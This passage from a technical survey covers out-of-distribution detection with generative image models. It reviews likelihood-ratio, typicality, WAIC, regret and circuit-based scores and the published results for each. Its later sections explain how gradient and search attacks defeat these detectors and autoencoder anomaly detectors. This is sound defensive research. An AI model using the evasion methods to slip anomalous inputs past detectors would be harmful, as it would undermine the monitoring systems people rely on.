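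The other, more specific part is that the model must assign the wrong class in that interior, even though a truck with slightly lower contrast is still a truck. This happens in the construction because Fetaya and colleagues chose a model that was wrong there. A model with the correct $\lambda_1$ would resist the attack. The proof rules out a general guarantee that a small divergence makes a generative classifier robust, but it does not imply that any particular trained classifier is vulnerable. Fetaya and colleagues note that their construction depends on the geometry of the data and not on how the model learns, and they leave open whether the weakness lies in the models or in the data.

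## Tests of corrected likelihood scores

An image can have a high likelihood because it is familiar or because it is simple. Several groups have tried to remove the effect of simplicity, usually by computing a different score from the same trained model.

### Subtracting a second code length

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the model with a background model trained on perturbed copies of the training images. Their score is

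$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(x),$$

and a low value signals novelty. Perturbation damages the content of an image more than its general statistics. Both models should therefore predict a smooth area well, and its contribution to the score should largely cancel.

The PixelCNNs of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh illustrate why this could work. Their local model, which uses only nearby pixels, could serve as the background for their full model. CIFAR-10 photographs take 3.25 bits per dimension under the local model and 3.12 under the full one, so their average log ratio is 0.13 bits per dimension. Images of house numbers take 2.13 under both, so their average log ratio is zero. The ratio therefore ranks the photographs as more normal, whereas likelihood alone ranks the house numbers higher by about one bit per dimension.

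Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor in place of the background model:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file in bits and a high value signals novelty. A file of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, so this is also a likelihood ratio. With the same full PixelCNN and the compressor FLIF, the average score is −0.80 bits per dimension for house numbers and −1.07 for photographs, which is the right order. For CelebA faces it is −1.11, so faces would look slightly more normal than the photographs.

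Serrà and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.950 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, reimplemented the score with the original Glow and got lower results:

| Outliers | AUROC, as published | AUROC, reimplemented |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.807 |
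| CelebA | 0.863 | 0.621 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.509 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.716 | 0.563 |

Serrà and colleagues had changed Glow's padding and removed a normalization layer. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why this would affect detection.

The correction can also make a working detector worse. When Glow is trained on SVHN, likelihood alone separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly, but the reimplemented score had an AUROC of only 0.438. CIFAR-10 images take many bits to encode under this model, but they also make large files, so subtracting file size removes the difference that made them easy to detect.

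### Typicality of a batch

Nalisnick and colleagues test whether the average likelihood of a batch of $M$ images is typical of the model:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|.$$

$\hat{H}$ is an estimate of the model's entropy, computed by averaging $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. The absolute value in $\hat\epsilon$ makes the test two-sided. The threshold is the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$ across 50 batches drawn from held-out normal images.

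Averaging over a batch of $M$ images reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. If the outliers' mean negative log-likelihood lies one standard deviation from the entropy, a single outlier is unremarkable, but for a batch of 25 the difference is five standard deviations of the batch average. The images in a batch must all come from the same source, however, so the test is of little use for finding one odd image among normal ones.

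The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged, with Glow as the model. The test flagged at most 2% of normal batches. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

| Trained on | Outliers | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
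| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well, flagging 44% of SVHN pairs, so the special calibration added little.

The test fails when outliers and normal images have similar average likelihoods. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the estimated entropy than that of new faces. Results also depend on the model: with a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches at every size in the table, but with a VAE it flagged 99% of batches of two images.

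### Disagreement between models

The Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC) penalizes images on which separately trained models disagree. Choi and colleagues compute it from five models:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

It targets errors in the estimated density, on the assumption that the models will agree about familiar images but not about unfamiliar ones.

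| Model and training set | Outliers | AUROC, one model | AUROC, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.568 | 0.796 |

Nalisnick and colleagues did not reproduce the perfect score on SVHN. When they trained five Glow models, WAIC gave the house numbers scores that overlapped with or exceeded those of the photographs. Choi and colleagues had used a different optimizer and stopped training early, but neither difference affected the result.

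WAIC's formula makes it sensitive to small differences between models. House numbers score about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, higher than photographs under the Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues first tested. To cancel this advantage, the variance must be at least 2,290 higher for house numbers than for photographs. If the models all gave each photograph the same likelihood, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would be enough. That is only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so slight changes in how much the training runs differ could determine whether the method works.

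Choi and colleagues were surprised by their own result. In their simulation with Gaussian data, WAIC, like likelihood, was highest at the centre of the distribution, so it shouldn't identify images outside the typical set. For the VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the Kullback–Leibler term alone detected MNIST better than WAIC did, with an AUROC of 0.871.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) designed *Likelihood Regret* for VAEs. For each test image, the method keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder to that one image. The score is the resulting rise in the lower bound $\mathcal{L}$:

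$$R(x) = \max_q \mathcal{L}(x, q) - \mathcal{L}(x, q_\phi),$$

where $q_\phi$ is the original encoder's distribution over codes. A large rise signals novelty, because training should already have fitted the encoder to normal images.

The bound equals $\log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z \mid x))$. Since the decoder is fixed, $\log p(x)$ is the same in both terms and cancels:

$$R(x) = \mathrm{KL}(q_\phi\,\|\,p(z \mid x)) - \min_q \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z \mid x)).$$

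Regret therefore measures how poorly the encoder infers the image's code, and a simple image's high likelihood does not directly make it look normal. The method would still miss an outlier whose code the encoder infers well. It also needs a separate optimization for every image, which makes it much slower than a single likelihood evaluation.

### Changing the contrast

Zhang and colleagues defeated the typicality test by changing the contrast of the outliers. When they doubled the contrast of SVHN images, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave those images the same distribution of likelihoods as CIFAR-10 images. A likelihood threshold can't separate the two datasets after this change, and the typicality test has no unusual average to detect.

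One would expect to need a factor of about two. It doubles the differences between neighbouring pixels, and if the model's predicted errors double too, each value takes one more bit to encode. That is close to the original gap of 1.075 bits per dimension under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow.

The table gives the typicality test's AUROC for batches of ten. A factor below 1 lowers the contrast.

| Glow trained on | Outliers | Contrast factor | AUROC before | AUROC after |
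|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 0.999 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.235 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.8 | 0.866 | 0.005 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.0 | 0.997 | 0.958 |

MNIST was an exception, as the test still detected it after a tenfold increase in contrast.

Most of the other results are well below chance, so the altered outliers looked more typical than new normal images. A likely reason is that the test estimates entropy from training images, which the model may fit better than new ones. New normal images would then be slightly off this estimate, and larger batches would make the offset clearer. The high-contrast SVHN results fit this explanation, since the AUROC fell from 0.392 for pairs to 0.272 for batches of ten.

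A typicality test can also use a flow's latent space, by checking whether the latent vector's length is close to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of latent values. Zhang and colleagues defeated this test by rescaling each outlier's latent vector to exactly that length and decoding it. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the decoded images were still clear digits and letters. Neither method of defeating typicality tests uses gradients.

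The evidence on likelihood ratios is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that changing the contrast can affect them too, but they left Ren and colleagues' ratio out of their comparison because it had no published results for flows. They did test Serrà and colleagues' score, using a Glow trained on SVHN:

| Outliers | Contrast factor | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.438 | 0.753 |
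| CIFAR-100 | 0.12 | 0.449 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.787 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | 0.08 | 0.831 | 0.814 |

Lowering the contrast made three of the four outlier sets easier to detect. Lower contrast reduces both the file size and the number of bits the model needs, so its effect on the score depends on which falls more. These results do not show that matching likelihoods makes a likelihood-ratio score fail.

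Zhang and colleagues' own detector, KLODS, measures how far a batch's latent vectors are from the standard Gaussian that the flow should produce. It splits each latent vector into shorter vectors of length $n$, computes their mean $\tilde\mu$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma$, and uses the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\log|\tilde\Sigma| + \mathrm{Tr}(\tilde\Sigma) + \tilde\mu^\top\tilde\mu - n\right).$$

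This method can detect correlations between latent values that likelihood misses. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC for batches of ten images was 0.998 on SVHN and 1.000 on the high-contrast version. For single images, it was 0.826 on SVHN and only 0.541 on CIFAR-100.

### Complexity that remains after correction

Subtracting file size from a score does not necessarily make the score independent of file size. Lu and colleagues found that Glow's score still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG complexity after being corrected by JPEG size.

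Suppose that an image's negative log-likelihood in bits is $a + bL + r$, where $L$ is its file size and $r$ is the part unrelated to size. The corrected score is then

$$S = a + (b - 1)L + r.$$

The subtraction removes the effect of size only if $b = 1$. Ordinary JPEG discards fine detail, whereas the likelihood depends on every pixel value, so $b$ may be well above 1. If $b$ were 3, two-thirds of the original effect would remain. A user could estimate $b$ from normal images and subtract $bL$, but this would weaken detection of outliers that differ from normal images mainly in complexity, such as random noise.

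A corrected score can have a better AUROC and still correlate strongly with image complexity. For example, the correction might rank most house numbers as less normal than most photographs, but still rank simple photographs as more normal than detailed ones. AUROC would improve, but most false alarms would still be on the most detailed normal images, and other kinds of simple outlier could still pass as normal. A better AUROC on one pair of datasets therefore can't show that a correction has removed the preference for simple images.

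### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon raise the entropy of outliers where the other corrections try to cancel its effect. If outliers from a source $Q$ receive Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that the average log-likelihood of normal data exceeds that of the noisy outliers by at least

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2\mathbb{H}(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - \mathbb{H}(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

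Here $P$ is the normal source and $P_\theta$ the model. The bound grows with $\sigma$, so enough noise guarantees the right order on average.

The outliers aren't known in advance, so their method, SPEM, adds noise to every image in proportion to how unfamiliar it looks. A network pretrained on a large image collection such as ImageNet extracts features from the test image, and SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between these features and those of any normal training image. It then adds noise with standard deviation $(1 - \lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and scores the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow.

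Kim and Yoon report that SPEM gave normal data a higher likelihood than outliers on ten pairs of datasets, including pairs on which likelihood already worked. It did about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. The flow then had no information about the image except the strength of the noise. An image with a similarity of 0.6 gets noise four times as strong as one with a similarity of 0.9, and the stronger noise takes about two more bits per value to encode, or 6,144 bits for a CIFAR-sized image.

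The noise-only result suggests that SPEM's ability to tell outliers from normal images comes mostly from the pretrained features. SPEM is therefore weak evidence that a flow's likelihood can detect unfamiliar content. SPEM also depends on a feature network trained on far more than the normal data.

### Likelihoods inside a probabilistic circuit

K, S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use more than the model's final likelihood. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables from distributions over single variables by repeatedly multiplying and averaging them. Each node of the circuit gives the probability of some subset of the variables. The method averages these probabilities over a batch and measures the distance from their expected values:

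$$\hat{d} = \|\mu_P - \hat\mu_Q\|_2.$$

For example, suppose a circuit multiplies the probabilities of two independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.8. Each bit's node then has an average likelihood of 0.68, and the final node has an average of 0.462. Now suppose the outliers' first bit is always 1 and their second is 1 with probability 0.63. The final average is still 0.462, but the averages for the two bits are 0.80 and 0.58, so the new distance detects the change.

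For suitably structured circuits, K and colleagues compute exact expected values and an approximate threshold directly from the circuit, without held-out normal data. They report better detection than likelihood, typicality and kernel-based tests on tabular data and MNIST.

However, the threshold holds for data drawn from the circuit, not from the real normal source. If the circuit fits imperfectly, a large enough batch of real normal data could fail the test. Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem with Glow. Their typicality test flagged every NotMNIST batch of 25 when they estimated Glow's entropy from training images, but none when they estimated it from Glow's own samples.

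The circuit method also works only on batches and, for now, only on discrete variables. It can't detect outliers that leave every node's average unchanged. If both bits in the example were fair coins, every input would have the same likelihood at every node, so the test would miss a source that always produced two 1s.

### Tuning and knowledge of the score

Most of these scores have adjustable settings, such as the perturbation for the background model, the compressor or the strength of added noise. Choosing these settings by how well they detect known outliers can inflate the reported performance. The simplest example is reversing the sign of the score. For Choi and colleagues' Glow model, this would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 0.925, but lower it to 0.244 on CelebA and to zero on random noise. A researcher who chose the sign using SVHN and reported only that result would seem to have solved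 the problem.

Tuning can also happen less obviously, during development. Choi and colleagues found that a VAE trained on FashionMNIST detected outliers poorly, and retrained it with one-tenth of the usual weight on the Kullback–Leibler term. They had a reason for the change, but they made it after seeing results on outliers that a user would not have. It would be fairer to fix every setting first and then test on different kinds of outliers, both simpler and more complex than the normal data.

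Of these corrections, typicality has had the clearest test by someone who knew how the score worked. Zhang and colleagues chose contrast factors to match the likelihoods that the typicality test uses, and rescaled latent vectors to the exact length that its latent version checks. They also used contrast changes to test KLODS and Serrà and colleagues' score, but these tests were less demanding because they chose the changes to match likelihoods, not to defeat either score.

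Choi and colleagues tested WAIC on inputs that a gradient attack had given high likelihood. A single VAE's likelihood had an AUROC of almost zero on them, while WAIC detected them perfectly. But the attack targeted only the likelihood, and an attacker who knew about WAIC would also try to make the models assign similar likelihoods. These experiments don't show how the background-model ratio, likelihood regret, SPEM and the circuit test would perform against an attack designed for them.

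## Gradient attacks on the likelihood of flows and autoregressive models

Changing an outlier's contrast can raise its likelihood without any knowledge of the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can do much more, because the likelihood of a flow or an autoregressive model is differentiable with respect to the image. The attacker can optimize the detector's score directly, whereas other attacks often need a surrogate objective.

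### Small offsets in a Gaussian

Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian whose variance in one direction is 0.0001, and the model has learned it perfectly. The standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, so an offset of 0.1 is ten standard deviations and costs

$$\frac{0.1^2}{2 \times 0.0001} = 50 \text{ nats}.$$

The density falls by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$. If the direction is a fine checkerboard over 100 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the offset changes each value by 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, which a viewer would barely notice.

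If the input is ordinary in every other direction, removing the checkerboard restores all 50 nats, and the density no longer provides any evidence of novelty. A person who called the picture an outlier because of its subject would still do so, since the subject hasn't changed.

The gradient leads directly to such patterns. At an offset $y$ in a direction with variance $\lambda$, the log-density has slope $-y/\lambda$. The slope's magnitude is 1,000 nats per unit for the checkerboard, but only 3 for a larger offset of 3 in a direction with variance 1, where reducing the offset by 0.1 would regain 0.3 nats.

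Pope and colleagues derive the best attack in the other direction, which makes a normal input look novel. If the total length of the change is limited to $\epsilon$, the change along each principal direction $i$ of the Gaussian is

$$\delta_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{2\eta\lambda_i - 1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\eta$ is the number that gives the change its full permitted length. The attack exaggerates the input's existing offsets, above all where the data vary least. Take an input one standard deviation from the mean in two directions, with variances 1 and 0.0001. With a budget of 0.1, nearly the whole change goes into the narrow direction, where the input moves from 1 to 11 standard deviations. This costs 60 nats.

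An attack that hides an outlier can raise its likelihood only by as much as the outlier's offsets had lowered it, but an attack on a normal input can lower its likelihood without limit. Both attacks work even on a perfect model, so neither depends on a training error.

### Normal images that Glow rejects

Pope and colleagues attacked Glow with projected gradient descent, using 32 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on LSUN bedroom photographs. The table gives the average bits per dimension of attacked test images for ordinary models, models trained only on attacked images, and "hybrid" models trained on equal parts clean and attacked images.

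| $\epsilon$ (out of 255) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked only | CIFAR-10, hybrid | LSUN, ordinary | LSUN, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.6 |

Changing each value by at most one grey level makes the average CIFAR-10 image about 8,900 bits less likely under the ordinary Glow model, which raises its negative log-likelihood by 2.9 bits per dimension. Doubling the limit increases the rise to 10.6 bits per dimension. This fits a Gaussian, where doubling a large perturbation roughly quadruples the rise. The next two doublings multiply the rise by about 30 and 6,300.

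A likely reason is that an unusual value can produce extreme scale factors in one coupling layer, which make more values extreme in the next layer. If the latent density accounts for most of the score at $\epsilon = 8$, the latent values have grown from their normal size of about 1 to around 1,700.

The 2.0 million figure is only a rough guide. Pope and colleagues found that Glow's scores on CIFAR-10 varied between evaluations at $\epsilon = 8$ and above, but hardly at all below that. They traced the variation to the noise that the evaluation adds to pixels and to the random starting values of Glow's mixing layers. Computing the determinant differently made the scores more stable. A few extreme images may also dominate the average, since the frog in their main example rose only from 1.6 to 150. On LSUN, the average never exploded and had nearly levelled off at 36.4 by $\epsilon = 32$.

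RealNVP was also vulnerable. At $\epsilon = 8$, 50 attack steps raised the average from 2.9 to 24.9 bits per dimension on CelebA and from 2.7 to 19.8 on LSUN. Both averages were still rising between 20 and 50 steps, so a longer attack would probably have raised them further. Random noise of the same size raised them only to 5.8 and 4.8, so most of the increase came from the direction of the change, not its size.

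A perfect model of clean photographs would also assign low density to patterns that photographs lack, so these results don't prove that the models' densities for the attacked images are wrong. But an attacker could still get legitimate images rejected with changes that nobody can see.

### A noise image that becomes more likely

In the reverse attack, Pope and colleagues started from an image of uniform random noise and took 100 steps towards higher likelihood. They describe the scores reached at $\epsilon = 8$ as on a par with those of normal images. Their main example, with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, reached 4.2 bits per dimension. For comparison, random noise scored 15.773 under the smaller Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues.

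This is a large improvement for the attacker, but the evidence is more limited than for attacks on normal images. It consists of example images, with no tabulated averages, and the score of 4.2 is still worse than the clean average of 3.4. The attack also used a perturbation size at which Pope and colleagues had found Glow's scores unstable.

A counting argument shows that the attack could not have done much better from this starting point. Because probabilities sum to one, at most $2^{3072L}$ images can have a score of $L$ bits per dimension or less. With $\epsilon = 8$, each value has at most 17 options, so each of those images is within reach of at most $17^{3072}$ others. There are $256^{3072}$ possible images. For most noise images to have a target within reach, $L$ must therefore be at least

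$$\log_2 \frac{256}{17} \approx 3.91.$$

No model of discrete images could give a typical noise image a score of 3.4 after so small a change. The 4.2 is close to the limit, which comes from the noise. A smoother outlier would start with fewer bits to remove, so we can infer little from this experiment about how far an attacker could lower the score of a photograph of the wrong subject.

### Training on attacked images

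Adversarial training teaches a model from attacked inputs. In a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the worst attack moves each input straight away from the mean, so retraining increases the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. With 3,072 dimensions, a variance of 1 and a perturbation one-tenth as long as the typical distance from the mean, Pope and colleagues' formulas give a variance of 1.21 after one round of retraining. That round reduces the drop in log-likelihood caused by the attack from 323 nats to 267, but lowers the log-likelihood of clean inputs by 26 nats. Ten rounds would reduce the drop to 48 nats but lower the log-likelihood of clean inputs by about 1,620. These formulas assume that each round perturbs the previous round's data again, by an amount that grows with their spread.

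Glow showed the same trade-off. Training only on attacked images limited the score at $\epsilon = 8$ to 5.8 bits per dimension, but raised the average on clean images from 3.4 to 4.7. The model had evidently learned to reproduce the perturbations, because an ordinary Glow gave this model's generated images scores about as bad as those of images attacked at the strength used in training.

The hybrid model kept nearly all of that protection. Clean images averaged 3.6 bits per dimension, and attacked images reached 5.9 at $\epsilon = 8$. Pope and colleagues note that an analogous mixture is known to fail for classifiers. The gap of 2.3 bits per dimension is still large, so a threshold might reject many of the attacked images.

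Their tables cover only attacks on normal images. The defence works by raising the density of altered images, which might make it easier to hide an outlier, but they did not measure this.

Adversarial training fails in the linear case if the attacker adds the same perturbation to every input. The most damaging perturbation points in the direction of least variance. Retraining on the shifted inputs moves the mean but leaves the variance unchanged, so Pope and colleagues conclude that the new model is as sensitive as the original.

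In the earlier example, a universal shift of 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats. Retraining on shifted inputs alone moves the model's mean by 0.1, so even an input at the original mean loses 50 nats. If the attacker then shifts that input the opposite way, it loses 200. Training on clean and shifted inputs in equal parts would instead give a mixture with a variance of 0.0026, so the opposite shift would lower the log-likelihood by only about 4 nats. The failure therefore applies to training on attacked inputs alone, not to the hybrid method.

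### PixelDefend and its defeat

Autoregressive models faced attackers earlier, as a defence for classifiers. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed that images altered to fool a classifier mostly lie where the training distribution has low probability. They trained a PixelCNN on clean images and ranked each test image $x$ against the $N$ training images:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of training images no more likely than } x}{N + 1}.$$

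A small $p$ signals novelty. For example, if 499 of 50,000 training images are no more likely than the test image, $p$ is 0.01. Thresholding $p$ is equivalent to thresholding the likelihood, but $p$ has the advantage of a known distribution when the test image comes from the training source.

The score detected several standard attacks on a classifier at $\epsilon = 8$, particularly those that made larger changes. It also detected random noise of the same size, which barely affected the classifier. But the attacks targeted only the classifier and were not designed to keep the likelihood high.

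PixelDefend also tries to repair attacked images. It goes through the pixel values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within a fixed range, 16 grey levels either way for CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Against the strongest attack tested at $\epsilon = 8$, the repair raised accuracy from 0% to 46%. With an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy reached 70%, compared with 32% for the best rival defence. The repair lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

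The repair step itself searches for a nearby image with higher likelihood. After this step, the $p$-values of images from two of the attacks were barely distinguishable from those of normal images. Changes of a few grey levels could therefore get an image past the detector. Song and colleagues also observed that PixelCNN easily reveals changes that lower the likelihood but not those that raise it. This left open whether an attacker could raise the likelihood and still fool the classifier.

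Song and colleagues had several reasons to think this would be hard. Gradients vanished when they differentiated through the whole repair process, and ten hours of computation produced 100 images, none of which fooled the system. When they tried to raise the likelihood with a standard optimizer, the likelihood usually fell. They also argued that the PixelCNN and the classifier had separate parameters, so a change that raised the likelihood would have little to do with one that caused a wrong label. They released their code and invited attacks.

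Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defeated the detector by pursuing both aims at once. Their attack minimises

$$\Big(m_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} m_j(x)\Big) - \lambda \log p(x),$$

where $m_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$, $y$ is the correct class and $\lambda$ sets the weight on likelihood. The part in brackets is negative once the classifier mislabels the image.

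Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.02 bits per dimension under the PixelCNN. A threshold of 4.68 flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of images from an attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. The same threshold caught none of the images from the joint attack, which had higher likelihoods than the originals. Fine detail lowers a photograph's likelihood, so an attacker can probably smooth some of it away to offset the drop in likelihood from the change that fools the classifier.

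Optimization was difficult because of how the model represented pixel values. Song and colleagues' PixelCNN gave a separate probability to each of the 256 levels. Uesato and colleagues instead described each pixel's distribution with a few smooth curves, as PixelCNN++ does. Ordinary gradient descent could then raise the likelihood.

Their threshold lies 1.66 bits per dimension above the clean average, so an input can pass even if it is less likely than a typical photograph. If Glow's scores are spread as widely, the noise image of Pope and colleagues, at 4.2 bits per dimension, would pass.

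Breaking the repair step required other methods. Uesato and colleagues estimated the gradient by making small random changes to the image and comparing the scores, which does not require differentiating through the repair. Accuracy at $\epsilon = 8$ fell to 10%, compared with 75% under an attack built for the undefended classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran the repair as usual but replaced it with an easily differentiated approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%, although they used a PixelCNN++ in place of the original model. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

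Only the joint attack of Uesato and colleagues tests likelihood as a detector, because the other two attacks target the repair step and the classifier together. All three start with normal CIFAR-10 images and change them slightly. A novelty detector that accepts a slightly altered image of a truck has arguably made no mistake, even if the classifier then labels it a frog.

Choi and colleagues point out that raising the likelihood of real outliers before classification is counterproductive, because it makes them look more familiar and then passes them to a classifier that has no correct label for them.

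In *AdvFlow* (2020), the attacker uses a trained flow to produce altered images whose distribution resembles that of clean data, so that detectors are less likely to flag them. More recent detectors of attacked images often do not use likelihood. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of inputs with a set of clean images, using the spread of a classifier's features and their response to added noise. The test reacts to any such difference in distribution, whether or not an attacker caused it.

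### Attacks that start from real outliers

Few published attacks on the likelihood of flows, VAEs or autoregressive models seem to start from real images of the wrong kind. Choi and colleagues' gradient attack on VAEs, which reduced the AUROC of likelihood to almost zero, used meaningless inputs. It mainly changed the reconstruction term of the VAE's bound, so the Kullback–Leibler term alone still detected every attacked input.

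Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, started from real outliers, but their search used only the detector's scores and no gradients. They described the permitted changes to an image with a short list of numbers $z$. One version uses five numbers for rotation, shift, scaling and shear, and another uses four for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third uses a GAN trained on the outlier dataset to generate new outliers from 64 numbers.

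If $g(z)$ is the resulting image and $f$ the detector's novelty score, the search draws samples from

$$p_f(z) \propto e^{-f(g(z))/T}.$$

Settings that make an outlier look familiar have higher probability, especially when the temperature $T$ is low. Random sampling helps the search escape settings that are only locally best. The search keeps the lowest-scoring image that it visits. The table gives the AUROC of models trained on CIFAR-10:

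| Outliers | Model | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scaling, shear | Colour and contrast | GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Glow | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CelebA | Glow | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| CelebA | PixelCNN++ | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.053 |

The results on faces are more informative than those on house numbers, because both models already ranked unaltered house numbers as more normal than photographs. Likelihood had been slightly higher for photographs than for faces, and adjusting four numbers eliminated this advantage. Changes to colour and contrast worked best, which is unsurprising because lowering an image's contrast usually raises its likelihood.

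Small pixel changes had almost no effect, raising the AUROC slightly. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a search without gradients has to explore 3,072 pixel values using only scores, while the other searches adjust between 4 and 64 numbers. A gradient attack like the one Pope and colleagues used on noise could be much more effective on faces.

Attacks would be harder on dataset pairs that likelihood separates well, such as photographs under a model trained on house numbers, because they would have to overcome a large difference in likelihood. Yoon and colleagues' results for Glow and PixelCNN++ do not include this case, since both models were trained on CIFAR-10.

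## Attacks that lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error

An autoencoder assigns no likelihood to its inputs, but its reconstruction error is as easy to differentiate as a flow's log-density. An attacker who wants to hide an anomaly $x$ looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\ \|(x+\delta) - g(f(x+\delta))\|^2,$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker has to choose $S$ so that the altered input is still an anomaly, and not, say, a handwritten 9 turned into a proper 4.

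### Small changes and free searches

Image studies usually meet this condition by changing each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. A search without this limit can end at any input with a low reconstruction error.

The linear autoencoder that rebuilds every input as the nearest point on the diagonal gives its normal points an error of 0.5 and the outlier (1, −1) an error of 2. If an attack may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, the best it can do is move the outlier straight towards the diagonal, which lowers the error to $2(1-\epsilon)^2$. This error matches that of the normal points only when $\epsilon$ reaches 0.5. A free search has no such limit on the input, so it can pick (100, 100), which has zero error.

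Bouman and Heskes point out that attackers can exploit such regions. Finding a point so far from the normal data shows where the detector fails, but it may not help an attacker who needs one particular anomaly accepted.

The attacker can also raise the error of normal points. In the same example, a change of $\epsilon$ raises it to $2(0.5+\epsilon)^2$. If the attacker alters both normal points and outliers, their errors become equal at $\epsilon = 0.25$, half the change needed when the attacker alters only the outlier.

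### Attacks on image detectors

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, attacked both normal and anomalous images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on one class at a time, and most of their tests used equal numbers of normal and anomalous images. They used projected gradient descent to raise the reconstruction error of every normal image and lower that of every anomaly.

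They used five datasets and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels where necessary. MVTec-AD holds photographs of 15 kinds of object and texture, with manufacturing defects as the anomalies, and ShanghaiTech holds surveillance video. For three of the datasets they also attacked each kind of image separately. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over classes where there are several, and $\epsilon$ in grey levels out of 255:

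| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Only anomalies altered | Only normal images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.167 | 0.051 |
| FashionMNIST | 16 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.284 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.550 | 0.332 | 0.111 | 0.034 |
| MVTec-AD | 2 | 0.667 | – | – | 0.032 |
| ShanghaiTech | 8 | 0.523 | – | – | 0.034 |

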